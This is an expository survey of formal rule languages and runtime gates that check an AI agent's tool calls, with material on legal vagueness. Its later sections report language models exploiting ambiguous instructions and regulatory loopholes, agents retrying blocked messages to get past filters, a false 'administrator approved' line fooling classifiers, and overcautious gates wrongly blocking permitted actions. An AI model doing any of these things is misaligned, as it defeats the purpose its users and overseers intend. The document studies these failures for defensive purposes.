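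R2 meets these conditions. The checker keeps one total for each pair of a recipient and a day, starting at zero. When the assistant proposes a transfer of *a* euros, the rule forbids it if the total plus *a* exceeds 1,000. Otherwise, the checker adds *a* to the total. The checker never has to reset a total at midnight, because each recipient has a new total for the next day.

There is no limit on the number of recipients or on the size of a transfer, so a program can't try every case. Ray's proof makes the search finite in two steps:

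1. **Merge the large numbers.** Once a total exceeds 1,000 it stays there, so the checker can treat every larger total as 1,001. In whole euros, that leaves 1,002 possible totals, from 0 to 1,001. The same applies to the size of a transfer.
2. **Keep one recipient and one day.** Payments to Ben do not affect the total for Carla. If a sequence of transfers breaks R2 for Carla on Monday, it still does so after the checker removes every other transfer. It is therefore enough to search the possibilities for one imaginary recipient on one day.

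The search is trivial for R2 alone, since a single transfer of 1,001 euros breaks the rule. The proof also covers larger sets of rules from the class, such as spending limits, quotas and bans that start when a user withdraws permission. Ray shows that the check takes polynomial space, meaning the memory needed grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of the rules. The time can grow much faster. For example, raising a limit from 1,000 to 1,000,000 adds only three digits to the rule but gives the checker about a thousand times as many totals to consider.

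Small changes can take a rule out of this class. If refunds reduced the day's total in R2, the counter could fall, and Ray's proof would no longer cover the rule. The rule might still be decidable, because a total that always stays between 0 and 1,000 has only finitely many values. A rule that no recipient may receive more than twice as much as another would be a more serious change, because it compares two counters. Ray notes that such comparisons can make rising counters as powerful as counters that can also fall.

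R2 belongs to the class only if a reliable clock supplies the day, so the proof cannot reveal a wrong time zone. Ray proves that a program can tell whether rules in the class forbid anything, but does not prove that it can tell whether two versions of the rules are equivalent.

### "For every" and "there is"

Rules can be undecidable even without counters. In *Using First-Order Logic to Reason about Policies*, Halpern and Weissman studied permissions written in first-order logic, which can make statements about every person or about some person. One such rule could be "if *f*, then Alice may read the file", where *f* is any statement in that logic. If nothing else is known, Alice's permission follows from the rule only if *f* is true in every possible situation. No program can decide that for every *f*, so none can decide for every such rule whether it gives Alice permission.

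Functions such as "the supervisor of x" can keep the question undecidable even after some forms of "for every" and "there is" are removed. They let a rule refer to the supervisor's supervisor and so on without end, like the chain of accounts in the office example. If the rules use no functions and "for every" is the only quantifier, the question is decidable but still hard.

Halpern and Weissman then define a smaller language, Lithium, in which a program can answer such questions quickly. They collected rules from libraries of many sizes and looked at large parts of the US health privacy rule and the law on who can receive Social Security. They could write these rules in Lithium, sometimes in several versions because the English was ambiguous. A fairly restricted language seems to cover much of what organisations want to state, at least for permissions.

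### Decidable but slow

Even simple yes-or-no rules can take a long time to check. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules* (Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues, 2024) proves that it is coNP-complete to decide whether a set of SLEEC rules without deadlines implies a given duty. A single counterexample shows that the duty doesn't follow, but no known method can quickly confirm in every case that there is no counterexample. The problem becomes easy if every condition is negative ("the user is not dressed") and every duty is positive, but few real sets of rules would fit that pattern.

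Checking rules in advance is difficult because the facts they depend on are still unknown. A robot can apply its rules at once if it already has the facts, such as whether the user is dressed and whether the user is distressed. Without them, a checker has to cover every combination, and each additional yes-or-no fact doubles the number of combinations.

Companies face the same problem when they check a business process, which is a flow chart of tasks such as opening an account or approving a loan. Each independent branch doubles the number of possible paths. In 2015 Guido Governatori and two colleagues studied processes with conditional duties and deadlines. For these processes, deciding whether *every* path fulfils the duties is coNP-complete, and deciding whether *at least one* path does is NP-complete. The second result means that a compliant path is easy to confirm but may be hard to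 find.

Suppose each branch of the process offers a choice between two tasks, and each duty requires at least one of three particular tasks. Finding a path that fulfils all the duties is then equivalent to choosing "true" or "false" for each branch so that every condition on a list holds. This is 3-SAT, a standard example of an NP-complete problem. These duties have no exceptions, running totals or vague terms, so the difficulty comes only from the number of combinations.

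These results describe the worst case, and real rules are often much easier to check, as the checking times for Cedar and SLEEC suggest. The table compares these languages with those from earlier sections.

| Language | What it can state | What a program can decide | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defeasible logic without variables | Exceptions and priorities, but no amounts or deadlines | Everything that follows from given facts | Time proportional to the size of the rule set |
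| Catala | Taxes, benefits and other calculations with exceptions | The result for any one case | Half a millisecond per household for French family benefits |
| Cedar | Who may do what, given the current facts, but no duties or memory | Whether two sets of rules allow the same requests, and similar questions | 75.1 milliseconds on average in small examples |
| Lithium | Permissions and bans with limited use of "for every" | Whether a permission follows and whether rules conflict | Fast even in the worst case |
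| First-order logic | Permissions and bans with any use of "for every" and "there is" | No general method for whether a permission follows | – |
| Input/output logic without variables | Duties, permissions and what follows from a breach | What duties follow from given facts | Intractable in the worst case |
| SLEEC without deadlines | Duties with exceptions | Whether a duty follows | coNP-complete |
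| SLEEC with deadlines | Duties, bans and fallbacks with time limits, but no variables | Five kinds of fault, though the search can miss situational conflicts | Under a minute for sets of 15 to 39 rules |
| Rules with counters that only rise | Spending limits, quotas and bans after an event, including R2 | Whether the rules forbid anything | Polynomial space |
| Rules with two counters that can rise, fall and be tested for zero | Any computation | No general method for whether the rules forbid anything | – |
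| MFOTL | Data, past events and deadlines, including R2, R3 and R4 if it can also add up amounts | No general method in advance, because it contains first-order logic | – |

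## Enforcing rules while an AI agent acts

While an agent is acting, a program can check one proposed action at a time against a past that is already known.

An agent built on a language model acts through tool calls, which are short structured requests such as `transfer(Ben, 600)`. The model only writes the request, and ordinary software carries it out. The bank can therefore put another program, called a gate here, between the two:

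1. The assistant proposes a tool call.
2. The gate compares the call with the rules and with a record of what has happened so far.
3. The gate lets the call through, blocks it or asks a person to decide.
4. The gate updates the record, and the assistant receives either the tool's result or a message that the call did not go through.

### One customer's transfers

To enforce R2, the limit of 1,000 euros a day per recipient, the gate keeps a running total for each recipient and day. For R3, the ban on transfers after a customer withdraws authority, it records whether that authority is in force. Suppose Anna has authorised the assistant to make transfers:

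| Time | Event | R2 | R3 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 09:00 | 600 euros to Ben | 0 + 600 ≤ 1,000 | In force | Allowed, and Ben's total becomes 600 |
| Monday 10:00 | 500 euros to Ben | 600 + 500 > 1,000 | In force | Blocked, and Ben's total stays at 600 |
| Monday 10:05 | 500 euros to Carla | 0 + 500 ≤ 1,000 | In force | Allowed, and Carla's total becomes 500 |
| Monday 14:00 | Anna withdraws authority | – | – | The gate records the withdrawal |
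| Monday 14:10 | 50 euros to Carla | 500 + 50 ≤ 1,000 | Withdrawn | Blocked |
| Tuesday 09:00 | 100 euros to Ben | 0 + 100 ≤ 1,000 | Withdrawn | Blocked |

Ben's total resets to zero on Tuesday, but the reset does not restore the authority Anna granted. The gate blocks every transfer, however small, until she grants it again.

The table assumes that the gate always receives confirmation of whether a payment succeeded. If the payment system stops responding during the first transfer, the gate has no record of whether Ben received the 600 euros. A gate that counts only payments confirmed as successful would let the assistant try again, and Ben might receive 1,200. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate that records each call before the tool runs and keeps the entry if the outcome remains unknown. This enforces Anna's daily limit, although a payment that never went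 out might count against it.

Sankar and colleagues also wrote a program that searches for a similar call the rules allow. After the gate blocks the payment of 500 euros to Ben, such a program could suggest 400, although that doesn't help if Anna owes him 500. They tried their program on 252 calls that their gate had blocked because of a particular value, such as the payment method for a refund, and it found an allowed alternative for 88.

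### What a gate can enforce

R2 and R3 are safety properties, which means that every violation can be detected at some finite point and nothing afterwards can undo it. R2 is violated when the day's total for a recipient passes 1,000 euros, so the gate only has to block the action that would take the total over that limit.

No one can observe a violation of the rule "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation." An assistant that has paid and sent no confirmation for a week has not yet broken it, because the confirmation may come next week. Only an endless record without a confirmation would break the rule, and every record that can be observed is finite.

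Ray proved that a gate can enforce only safety properties if it acts before irreversible actions and meets two conditions. It must be sound, meaning that the actions it lets through never break the rule, whatever the agent proposes. It must also be transparent, meaning that it never blocks or changes anything an agent does while complying. The payment rule shows why:

1. The assistant proposes a payment. An assistant that will confirm later would make the same proposal, so a transparent gate has to let the payment through.
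2. The assistant then does other things, such as checking balances. A confirmation could still follow each of them, so the gate has to let them through as well.
3. If the assistant continues like this for ever, the gate has allowed an endless record with no confirmation. It has let the assistant break the rule, so it isn't sound.

Conversely, a gate can enforce any safety property that can be complied with, provided the gate can tell from the record whether the next action would violate that property. Some older theoretical models could also enforce the payment rule by holding back each payment until the confirmation arrived and then releasing both. This fails if the assistant has to see the result of the payment before it can confirm the payment.

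A deadline, such as 24 hours for the confirmation, turns the payment rule into a safety property, since any violation is visible when the time is up. But a gate that can only block actions still can't enforce the rule, because it can't stop time from passing. The bank's rule R4, which requires the bank to tell a customer about a mistaken transfer within 24 hours, has this form, so the bank needs a program that can also act to enforce it.

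### Causing actions as well as blocking them

Hublet, Lima and colleagues, in *Proactive Real-Time First-Order Enforcement*, describe such a program, which they call an enforcer. They divide events by what the enforcer can do about them:

- It can prevent a **suppressable** event, such as a transfer.
- It can bring about a **causable** event, such as a standard message to a customer.
- It can only take note of an **only-observable** event, such as a customer's withdrawal of authority.

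The enforcer can step in before an action it can suppress, respond after an event it could not prevent, or act just before the clock advances, even if nothing else is happening. The last option lets it meet deadlines. Hublet and colleagues give the example of a duty to delete personal data within 30 days of a request. If the system has not deleted the data by the last moment, the enforcer orders the deletion.

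R4 works the same way. Suppose the log records a mistaken transfer at 10:00 on Monday, and the assistant doesn't tell the customer. Just before the 24-hour deadline on Tuesday, the enforcer sends her a standard message. If the assistant had told her at 09:30 on Tuesday, the enforcer would have done nothing, so it doesn't interfere with an assistant that complies.

Their tool, WhyEnf, takes a formula in the temporal logic MFOTL and a list of the suppressable and causable events. Before the system starts, WhyEnf checks whether it can guarantee that the system will keep to the formula. No program can decide this for every formula, so WhyEnf accepts only formulas of certain forms, for which Hublet and colleagues proved that their method works. For a rule of the form "if A, then B", the enforcer must be able to prevent A or cause B:

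- **R3** passes the check if transfers are suppressable. The enforcer blocks any transfer for which the log doesn't show a valid authorisation.
- **R4** passes if messages to customers are causable. The enforcer can't prevent the mistaken transfer, because nobody knows about the mistake until afterwards.

WhyEnf also requires a finite deadline for R4, and the customer and the transfer must already appear in the log so that the enforcer can determine which messages to send. Similarly, Hublet and colleagues confirmed that their corrected formula for Article 7(1) of the GDPR is enforceable if the system queries the enforcer before processing any data.

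The rule "Every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation" fails WhyEnf's check because it has no deadline. If confirmations are causable, the bank can add a deadline, such as one day, and enforcing the stricter rule will also enforce the original. Enforcement is then not transparent, because the enforcer will sometimes send a confirmation that the assistant was going to send later.

The list of suppressable and causable events needs as much care as the formula. Suppose the bank marked `authorises` as causable because its software can write that entry in the log. An enforcer could then satisfy R3 by recording an authorisation that Anna never gave.

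WhyEnf can't handle R2 because it can't add up amounts. *Scaling Up Proactive Enforcement*, by Hublet, Lima and colleagues, presents WhyEnf's successor, EnfGuard, which supports counts and sums. In tests on six sets of rules and system logs, EnfGuard handled up to 1,000 to 10,000 events per second. That is far more than one assistant would produce, but tests on logs can't show how an AI agent would react to the enforcer's interventions.

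### AgentSpec

Tools built specifically for AI agents mostly use simpler rules. In AgentSpec, a language that Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AGENTSPEC*, designed for this purpose, a rule consists of a trigger, a check and an enforcement:

```
rule @inspect_transfer
trigger Transfer
check   !is_to_family_member
enforce user_inspection
end
```

The exclamation mark means "not". Before each transfer, the program checks whether the recipient is a family member and, if not, asks the user to approve the transfer. A rule can also stop the agent, carry out a fixed action or prompt the language model to reconsider.

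The rule is easy to read, but `is_to_family_member` is a separate Python function. Wang and colleagues imagine a user who often sends money to a son called Bob. If the function compares only first names, a transfer to a colleague called Bob will go through without approval, and an auditor who reads only the rule won't notice.

They tested AgentSpec in three domains:

- **Running code.** An agent received 750 risky instructions, such as to post sensitive files online. It tried to run code in 422 cases, and the rules flagged 333 of them.
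- **Household tasks.** Without rules, a robot carried out up to 79% of the dangerous instructions in a category, such as pouring water onto a laptop. With rules, it carried out none. Its success on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%.
- **Driving.** In eight scenarios based on violations of traffic law, a self-driving system with rules complied every time.

Wang and colleagues report that the rules caught over 90% of unsafe code, but the rules flagged only 333 of 422 programs, or 79%. The higher figure seems to exclude two categories in which the agent did not write the flaw it was instructed to write. Wang and colleagues inspected the 333 flagged programs and judged 58 of them harmless.

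They also wrote the rules from descriptions of the risks in the tests. The results therefore show that AgentSpec can express useful rules, but not that a company would think of the right ones. OpenAI's model o1 did less well when it wrote the rules. One of its rules banned the robot from pouring any liquid, so the robot could no longer water a plant. Under o1's rules, the self-driving system complied in only five of the eight scenarios. Checking the conditions caused little delay, taking under three milliseconds on average, compared with 25 seconds for a typical run of the code agent.

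### Blocking, requiring, allowing and asking

Asking the user is a weak safeguard if it happens too often, because people get used to the requests and stop reading them. Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, therefore propose asking only in doubtful or high-stakes cases. They illustrate this with a calendar assistant whose user has an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease. The appointment clashes with a work meeting, so the assistant moves the meeting and mentions the reason in an email to a colleague. The proposal has four tiers:

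| Tier | What happens | Calendar example |
|---|---|---|
| Blocklist | The gate always refuses | Emailing private details of an event to someone who isn't attending it |
| Mustlist | The assistant has to do it | Emailing every attendee after changing an event |
| Allowlist | The call goes ahead without a question | The first such email to each attendee |
| Confirmation | The user decides | Including private information in an email |

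A gate alone can't enforce the mustlist. It can refuse every other call until the assistant sends the emails, but it can't make an idle assistant send them. The blocklist depends on labels that mark each piece of data as private or public, and Doshi and colleagues want toolmakers to supply the labels.

Doshi and colleagues modelled the calendar assistant in Alloy, a program that searches all sequences of events up to a fixed length. Alloy quickly found sequences that leaked private data when there were no rules, and found none once the rules were added. They had not yet built the program that would enforce the tiers on a real agent.

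### From a company's policy to checks on tool calls

Two systems from autumn 2026 turn a company's written policy into a gate on an agent's actions. Researchers tested both on τ²-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves simulated customers of companies such as an airline and an online shop. The agent receives the company's policy and a set of tools. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) points out that the airline's policy warns twice that the booking system does not check whether a cancellation is allowed. An agent that ignores the policy can therefore cancel a ticket it shouldn't.

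*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) uses a language model to match each clause of a policy with tools and with conditions from a fixed list, such as "the user has confirmed". The model does this five times, and only rules that win a majority are kept. An ordinary program then repairs or rejects rules that could never work. For example, the shop's policy requires the agent to identify customers first. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool, including the two that identify customers, until the agent had identified the customer. When Yu and colleagues switched all these checks off, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 shop rules could not work.

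Such checks can't detect a rule that works but has the wrong meaning. For example, a phone company's policy told the agent to check that a bill is overdue before requesting payment. The model's rule banned payment requests while a bill was overdue, the only time they are appropriate. Yu and colleagues caught this error by replaying old conversations. The rule would have blocked 47 of the 49 payment requests in conversations that had ended successfully.

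In the main test, they used a separate set of handwritten rules to count violations among the changes the agent made to bookings, orders and customer records:

| | Airline, no gate | Airline, gate | Shop, no gate | Shop, gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes made | 353 | 116 | 611 | 582 |
| Changes that broke the policy | 234 (66.3%) | 3 (2.6%) | 188 (30.8%) | 40 (6.9%) |
| Tasks completed | 39.2% | 47.6% | 52.4% | 50.2% |

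Neither difference in completed tasks is statistically significant. The 66.3% rate depends on a strict reading of the policy, under which the customer must confirm each change separately. If one "yes" can cover several announced changes, the airline's rate without a gate is 36.8%.

With the gate, the airline agent made a third as many changes as without it and still completed at least as many tasks. This is partly because a forbidden change usually makes the agent fail the task anyway, and partly because the right outcome is often to change nothing. A second model, Llama-3.3-70B, made 28 changes in 250 conversations with the gate but completed 117 tasks, so it completed at least 89 of them without changing anything. If a company's customers mostly make legitimate requests, a gate might help less and block more useful actions.

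Some of the refusals were wrong. The airline forbids flight changes on basic economy tickets but allows cabin upgrades, and the compiled rule blocked both. Yu and colleagues found four wrongful refusals of this kind in a sample of blocked calls. Comparing the compiled rules with the handwritten ones could not have revealed the error, because the handwritten rules contained it too. The gate also can't enforce clauses that the model left out. More than half of the shop's remaining violations fell under two such clauses, one of which limits where a refund may go.

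Sankar and colleagues relied more on people, who reviewed and corrected rules that an AI system had drafted for the benchmark's airline, shop and phone company. The final 45 rules cover 43 tools and are written in the proof assistant Lean. They can refer to the past with operators such as `ONCE` and `SINCE`, and Sankar and colleagues proved that the gate applies them exactly as their formal meaning requires. The gate allows a call only if it can evaluate every relevant rule. This handles missing information more safely than Cedar, which ignores a ban it cannot evaluate.

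Five language models each attempted 278 tasks. Without the gate, the agents carried out at least 33 forbidden calls, in 28 of the 1,390 conversations, and with it they carried out none. They completed 72.7% of tasks without the gate and 68.9% when the gate reported only that a call had not gone through. When it also named the broken rule and gave a hint, they completed 70.9%, which is not significantly different from the rate without the gate.

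Yu and colleagues counted far more violations than this on the same benchmark. The two teams tested different models and counted violations by different rules, so neither figure is a good estimate for another company's agent.

A gate reduces task success much more when its permissions don't fit the job. In a second test, Sankar and colleagues let agents read records but not change anything, and success on legitimate tasks fell from 53.1% to 12.5%. It stayed at about 75% for a phone company whose customers rarely needed changes. Letting a language model decide which calls to allow can also reduce task success. In one of Ray's experiments, a small model that judged each call blocked 78% of them, and task success fell from 25.4% to 18.0%.

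### What the guarantee depends on

Sankar and colleagues prove that any call the gate allows satisfies the formal rules, given the information in the record. This guarantee protects a customer only if three further conditions hold.

Every relevant action has to pass through the gate. If the bank's assistant can also set up standing orders but the gate checks only the `transfer` tool, the assistant can exceed the limit in R2 without making a forbidden transfer. Sankar and colleagues also point out that a gate on tool calls doesn't cover the text of the agent's replies.

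The record has to be accurate and up to date. Hublet and colleagues require the system to report every event that the rules refer to, in the right order. The enforcer must also decide quickly enough that the system can report an event and carry out the resulting command between two ticks of the enforcer's clock. If Anna's withdrawal takes two minutes to reach the enforcer, a transfer made in those two minutes will go through.

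Some facts can be recorded only by interpreting what people write. Yu and colleagues accept facts from tool results and the customer's messages, but never from the agent's own statements, so an agent's mistaken belief that the customer has agreed can't enter the record. The system must still determine whether the customer's words amount to a confirmation. Sankar and colleagues used a language model to simulate a confirmation screen, and the model sometimes recorded confirmations incorrectly.

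Finally, the predicates have to be right. The gate only has to compare numbers to check R2, but to check R1 it has to determine whether an email contains personal data, a judgement about meaning that a program can get wrong. Ray's theorem takes such judgements as given. If a program misses the home address in an email to someone outside the approved list, the gate will treat the email as complying with R1 and send it.

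## Vague terms and cases nobody foresaw

A home address is clearly personal data, so a program that fails to flag one has made a mistake. But suppose the assistant emails a builder that the owner of the yellow house next to the church will be away until Friday. The message contains no name or address, yet everyone in the village would know whose house is empty. Once the gate has a "true" or "false" for `personal_data(M)`, it can apply R1 exactly, but the bank's staff might disagree about which value is right for this message.

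A longer definition only moves the vagueness into other words. The GDPR defines personal data as information relating to an identified or identifiable person, so the bank still has to decide whether a yellow house makes its owner identifiable. In "Formalism and Rule-Scepticism", a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued that guides to interpretation can reduce such doubts but cannot remove them, because the guides also consist of general words that need interpreting.

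### Vehicles in the park

General terms have a property Hart called open texture, which means that ordinary usage doesn't settle whether they cover some cases. His example is a rule that bans vehicles from a park. A car is clearly a vehicle, but bicycles, roller skates and a child's electric toy car share only some of a car's features. Someone has to decide whether they are enough like a car in the respects that matter.

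The idea of open texture comes from the philosopher Friedrich Waismann. Zeifert's *Rethinking Hart* recounts two of his examples, a gigantic cat and a friend who disappears. Most people wouldn't call "cat" a vague word, but they would hesitate over whether to call the gigantic creature a cat. A term can therefore have open texture even if every case so far has been clear.

Hart thought a perfectly precise language would not solve this, because legislators are "men, not gods". They can't foresee every combination of circumstances, so they haven't decided what they want in the ones they miss. The people who banned cars from the park had decided that quiet mattered more than driving there. They had not weighed quiet against a child's enjoyment of a toy car, and they have to when the first one arrives.

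A formal language makes it easy to skip that choice. A drafter might write:

`vehicle(X) if has_motor(X) and has_wheels(X)`

With the meaning of "vehicle" fixed, a program can decide every case. But the rule now bans the toy car, and also electric wheelchairs, which the drafter didn't think of when fixing the meaning. Hart objected that freezing meanings in this way settles future questions "in the dark". He thought it worst when a word must have the same meaning in every rule of a legal system, as it would if all the rules shared a single predicate for "child".

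### Vagueness, ambiguity and missing facts

Doubts about how a rule applies can have different causes, and a formal language removes only one of them.

- **A vague term.** Suppose a customer will lose her flat tomorrow unless the assistant sends her bank statement to a landlord who is not on the approved list. Everyone knows the facts, but is losing a flat "serious harm"? Witt and colleagues found similar terms in the Australian Copyright Act, such as "the ordinary course of a business".
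- **An ambiguous sentence.** Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes*, tested tax rules with conditions like "lives in Texas and is married or has donated to charity". An unmarried New Yorker who has donated meets this condition if it means `(Texas AND married) OR donated`, but not if it means `Texas AND (married OR donated)`. Both readings are exact, and a drafter can choose between them with brackets.
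- **A fact nobody can establish.** A customer types that she has chest pains and then stops answering. If nobody ever learns whether she was ill, better wording can't supply the answer. The law can only specify what to assume, as the British Nationality Act did for abandoned babies whose parents nobody could trace.

Real cases often involve more than one of these doubts. Witt and colleagues list "sufficient acknowledgment" of a work as a vague term, and they also treat it as a question of fact that depends too much on the circumstances for coders to settle in advance.

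### Rules and standards

Lawyers use "rule" in a narrower sense when they contrast rules with standards. Korobkin (2000), in *Behavioral Analysis and Legal Form*, defines a rule, such as a speed limit of 65 miles an hour, as stating a definite result that follows from particular facts. A standard, such as a duty to drive with reasonable care, leaves more to the judgement of whoever applies it. The bank's limit of 1,000 euros in R2 is a rule, while the exception for serious harm in R1 is a standard.

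In *Rules versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) distinguishes rules, whose content lawmakers decide before people act, from standards, whose content a court decides afterwards. Rules therefore usually cost more to write, while standards cost more to interpret and apply. This favours a rule for an assistant that sends thousands of messages a day, since the bank pays for the drafting once. But a rule may cover cases it shouldn't and miss cases it should.

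Hart suggests that a rule works well, with little of that risk, if few circumstances would change our view of the act. Killing is an example, since the law can state the main exceptions, such as self-defence, fairly simply. Careful driving is harder to cover with a rule because stopping to look and listen usually causes only a short delay, but that delay may be fatal if the driver is taking a bleeding man to hospital.

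R3, which bans transfers after a customer withdraws authority, is closer to the rule against killing, while "serious harm" is closer to the requirement to drive carefully. Hart also describes a compromise in which a legislature requires a "fair rate" or a "safe system" of work, and an agency that knows the industry turns this into specific rules before anyone faces a penalty. The bank's board could likewise keep the words "serious harm" and let its compliance team publish rules for common situations.

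### A list, a person or a classifier

Something still has to give the gate a value for each message. The bank could define personal data by a list:

```
personal_data(M) if contains_home_address(M)
personal_data(M) if contains_account_number(M)
personal_data(M) if contains_date_of_birth(M)
```

An auditor can read the list and argue about it. But the list misses the yellow house, and it covers a piano teacher's home address even if she prints it on her advertisements. A list works even worse for serious harm, because emergencies are rare and varied. If the list omits an emergency, the ban stays in force even though someone may be in danger.

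A person could recognise the yellow house, but reading 10,000 messages a day at 30 seconds each would take 83 hours, a day's work for about ten people. Judging serious harm takes less labour, because the question arises only when R1 would otherwise block a message, but it is hard to answer in time.

The remaining option is a classifier, a program that learns from examples people have labelled. It gives each message a score, and the gate blocks messages that score above a threshold. People still choose the labels, so the classifier copies their decisions about doubtful cases. It also scores cases unlike any of its examples, which can hide the fact that nobody has yet decided how to treat them.

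### How many mistakes to expect

Suppose the assistant sends 10,000 messages a day, of which 50 break R1. The classifier misses 5% of the violations and wrongly flags 2% of the innocent messages:

| | Violations | Innocent messages |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 50 | 9,950 |
| Flagged | 47.5 | 199 |
| Let through | 2.5 | 9,751 |

The classifier catches about 47 violations a day and raises 199 false alarms, so four out of five flagged messages break no rule. It still misses about 900 violations a year. A lower threshold might reduce the share of violations missed to 1% but raise the share of compliant messages flagged to 10%. The bank would then catch two more violations a day but have to deal with almost 800 more false alarms.

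Ray proved a limit on how far anyone can improve this trade-off without more information. The best method ranks messages by how much more often their features occur in violations than in innocent messages, then blocks from the top down. For any permitted rate of misses, this blocks the fewest innocent messages. Adding a second classifier, or taking a vote among five, can't beat this method, because the combination still uses the same information. A combination can, however, improve on a single classifier that falls short of the limit.

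For example, an email to a plumber that mentions "14 Mill Lane" may refer to a customer's home or to a shop. A gate that checks only the text can't tell identical emails apart, however good its software is. Looking up where the customer lives may allow a better trade-off.

The limit applies to single decisions that do not affect what happens next. But an assistant may reword a blocked message and try again. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of slipping past the classifier, the chance that at least one of three attempts would get through is about 14%. Ray shows that two systems with equally accurate classifiers and identical behavior without a gate can need different amounts of blocking to stay safe, because their agents respond differently to being blocked.

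### A guarantee that blocking everything can meet

The bank may want a guarantee about future misses as well as an estimate. In the method Ray uses, the bank collects known violations and sets the threshold so that few of them would have got through. If future violations come from the same kind of source as the collected ones, a statistical theorem limits the average share that the gate will miss. But a gate that blocks every message also meets this guarantee, since it misses no violations.

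Ray tried the method with 23 classifiers on 132 short instructions for AI agents, 35 of them malicious. When the target was to miss at most 5% of malicious instructions, the method made every classifier block everything. With a target of 10%, a classifier based on the model Gemma-2-9B missed 1% of the malicious instructions but blocked 78% of the innocent ones.

The small number of examples seems to explain the result at 5%. Ray set each threshold with half of the data, which contained only 17 or 18 malicious instructions. The standard form of the method adds one imaginary miss as a precaution. With 18 examples and no real misses, that gives a miss rate of 1 in 19, or 5.3%, so even a perfect classifier would have had to block everything to meet the target. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that classifiers can't reach a miss rate of 5%, though it does show the risk of using small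 samples.

Someone may also try to fool the classifier. When Ray added a short false statement that an administrator had already approved the action, the share of malicious instructions missed rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for 8 of 11 classifiers.

### What no filter can decide

A better classifier can reduce these errors, but for some policies no filter can avoid them all. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) studies filters that read a language model's output before anyone receives it. A perfect filter blocks every forbidden text and lets every permitted one through. The paper proves that if the model can produce any finite text, a perfect filter exists exactly when the policy is decidable.

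Policies about wording pass this test. A program can look for a list of banned phrases, or for a pattern such as one word without another directly after it, by reading the text once. Policies about truth or effects can fail it:

- **Truth.** No program can recognise exactly the false statements of arithmetic with addition and multiplication. This follows from Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem of 1931.
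- **What a program does.** Take any harmless program and add a final line that deletes a customer's files. The result is harmful if and only if the original program stops, so a perfect filter for harmful programs could solve Turing's halting problem.
- **What a reader does.** The same argument works for messages to a reader who carries out any instructions exactly, with unlimited time and memory. Amer and colleagues note that people are not such readers, so the proof does not cover persuasion.

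For policies like these, any filter that blocks everything forbidden must also block infinitely many permitted texts. These mistakes may still be very rare in practice. For any fixed pattern of use, there is a filter that blocks everything forbidden and almost never blocks anything permitted, though no general method can construct it.

The proof also does not rule out perfect filters in restricted cases. If messages have a maximum length, there are only finitely many, so a complete list of the forbidden ones exists in principle. Arithmetic with addition alone is decidable. If every program must stop within a known number of steps, the filter can run each one in a safe copy of the system and see what it does.

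Checking actions as they happen avoids the problem in another way. A gate that sees every action and can stop it doesn't have to predict whether a program will delete a file, because it can refuse the deletion when the program attempts it. A gate can enforce R2 and R3 this way. R1 is harder to enforce because the forbidden act is sending a text, so the gate has to judge the text first.

The yellow house is difficult because nobody has defined exactly which texts contain "personal data". These results don't explain that difficulty, because the proofs assume an exact set of forbidden texts and concern whether a program can recognise its members. Without such a set, even a computer with unlimited time would have no right answer to find.

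### Keeping the letter and defeating the purpose

A rule can also go wrong when its terms are perfectly clear. Fuller (1958), in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, a reply to Hart, imagines a law against sleeping in railway stations. The police arrest a passenger who nodded off in his seat at three in the morning while waiting for a late train. They also arrest a man who has brought a blanket and pillow but hasn't yet fallen asleep. A formal version might be:

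`fine(P) if asleep(P) and in_station(P)`

The program fines the passenger and releases the man with the blanket. It is correct about which of them is asleep, and the meaning of "asleep" is clear, but the law was presumably meant to stop people from spending the night on the benches. A drafter can add an exception for passengers with tickets, but will then need others for a parent with a sleeping child or a cleaner on a break. Defeasible rules make exceptions easy to write, but someone still has to think of each one first.

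Fuller went further and held that the wording of a rule never determines a result by itself, as Schauer (2008) explains in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*. He thought we find it easy to apply a ban on vehicles in the park to a car only because we can see that any likely purpose of the ban, whether quiet or safety, would exclude cars. His counterexample was a working army truck that local people want to mount in the park as a war memorial. The truck is clearly a vehicle, but excluding it may not serve the ban's purpose.

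The stronger claim seems doubtful for R2, since staff can apply a limit of 1,000 euros without discussing its purpose. But R2 can fail in the way Fuller describes. A fraudster with ten accounts, each counted as a separate recipient, can receive 10,000 euros in a day without the assistant breaking the rule. If the bank wanted to limit how much a customer can lose to fraud, R2 has not achieved that.

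### Language models and loopholes

Language models can exploit such gaps even when they can tell what someone meant. Choi and colleagues told models to keep as many objects as possible but to comply with a user, who then asked for "some" of them. Llama-3.1-70B handed over only one object in 318 of 480 trials, though in a separate test it always answered correctly that the user wanted more than one. With the ambiguous tax rules, some models tended to choose whichever reading reduced the tax, and changed their reading when the researchers swapped the rates. Other models mostly did what the user meant. All the models tested are now old.

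Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, tested whether training can produce this behaviour when nobody asks the model to find loopholes. They took 32 real sets of rules, on subjects from air fares to drug patents, and removed the amendments that had closed known loopholes. A model read the rules and the scoring system and proposed plans, and a second model simulated the results. Training then rewarded plans that scored well. When a plan exploited a loophole, the system added a ban on it and training continued.

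The trained model rediscovered 61% of the loopholes that the amendments had closed, and 91% of the strategies it found matched a real loophole. In the air-fare case, its plan included buying a cheaper ticket to a more distant city and getting off at the connection. It also included taking only hand luggage, because checked bags go on to the final destination, and not linking the booking to a frequent-flyer account, which could help the airline detect the skipped flight. The plan matched nine of the ten amendments.

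Training may have contributed less than these figures suggest. Without training, the same model found 54% of the loopholes when it could make as many attempts. The loopholes and their repairs were already public, so the model may have read about some of them. On 40 invented sets of rules, the trained model found about 52% of the loopholes, no more than the best method without training. The study is good evidence that models can find loopholes in written rules, but weaker evidence that training gives them this ability.

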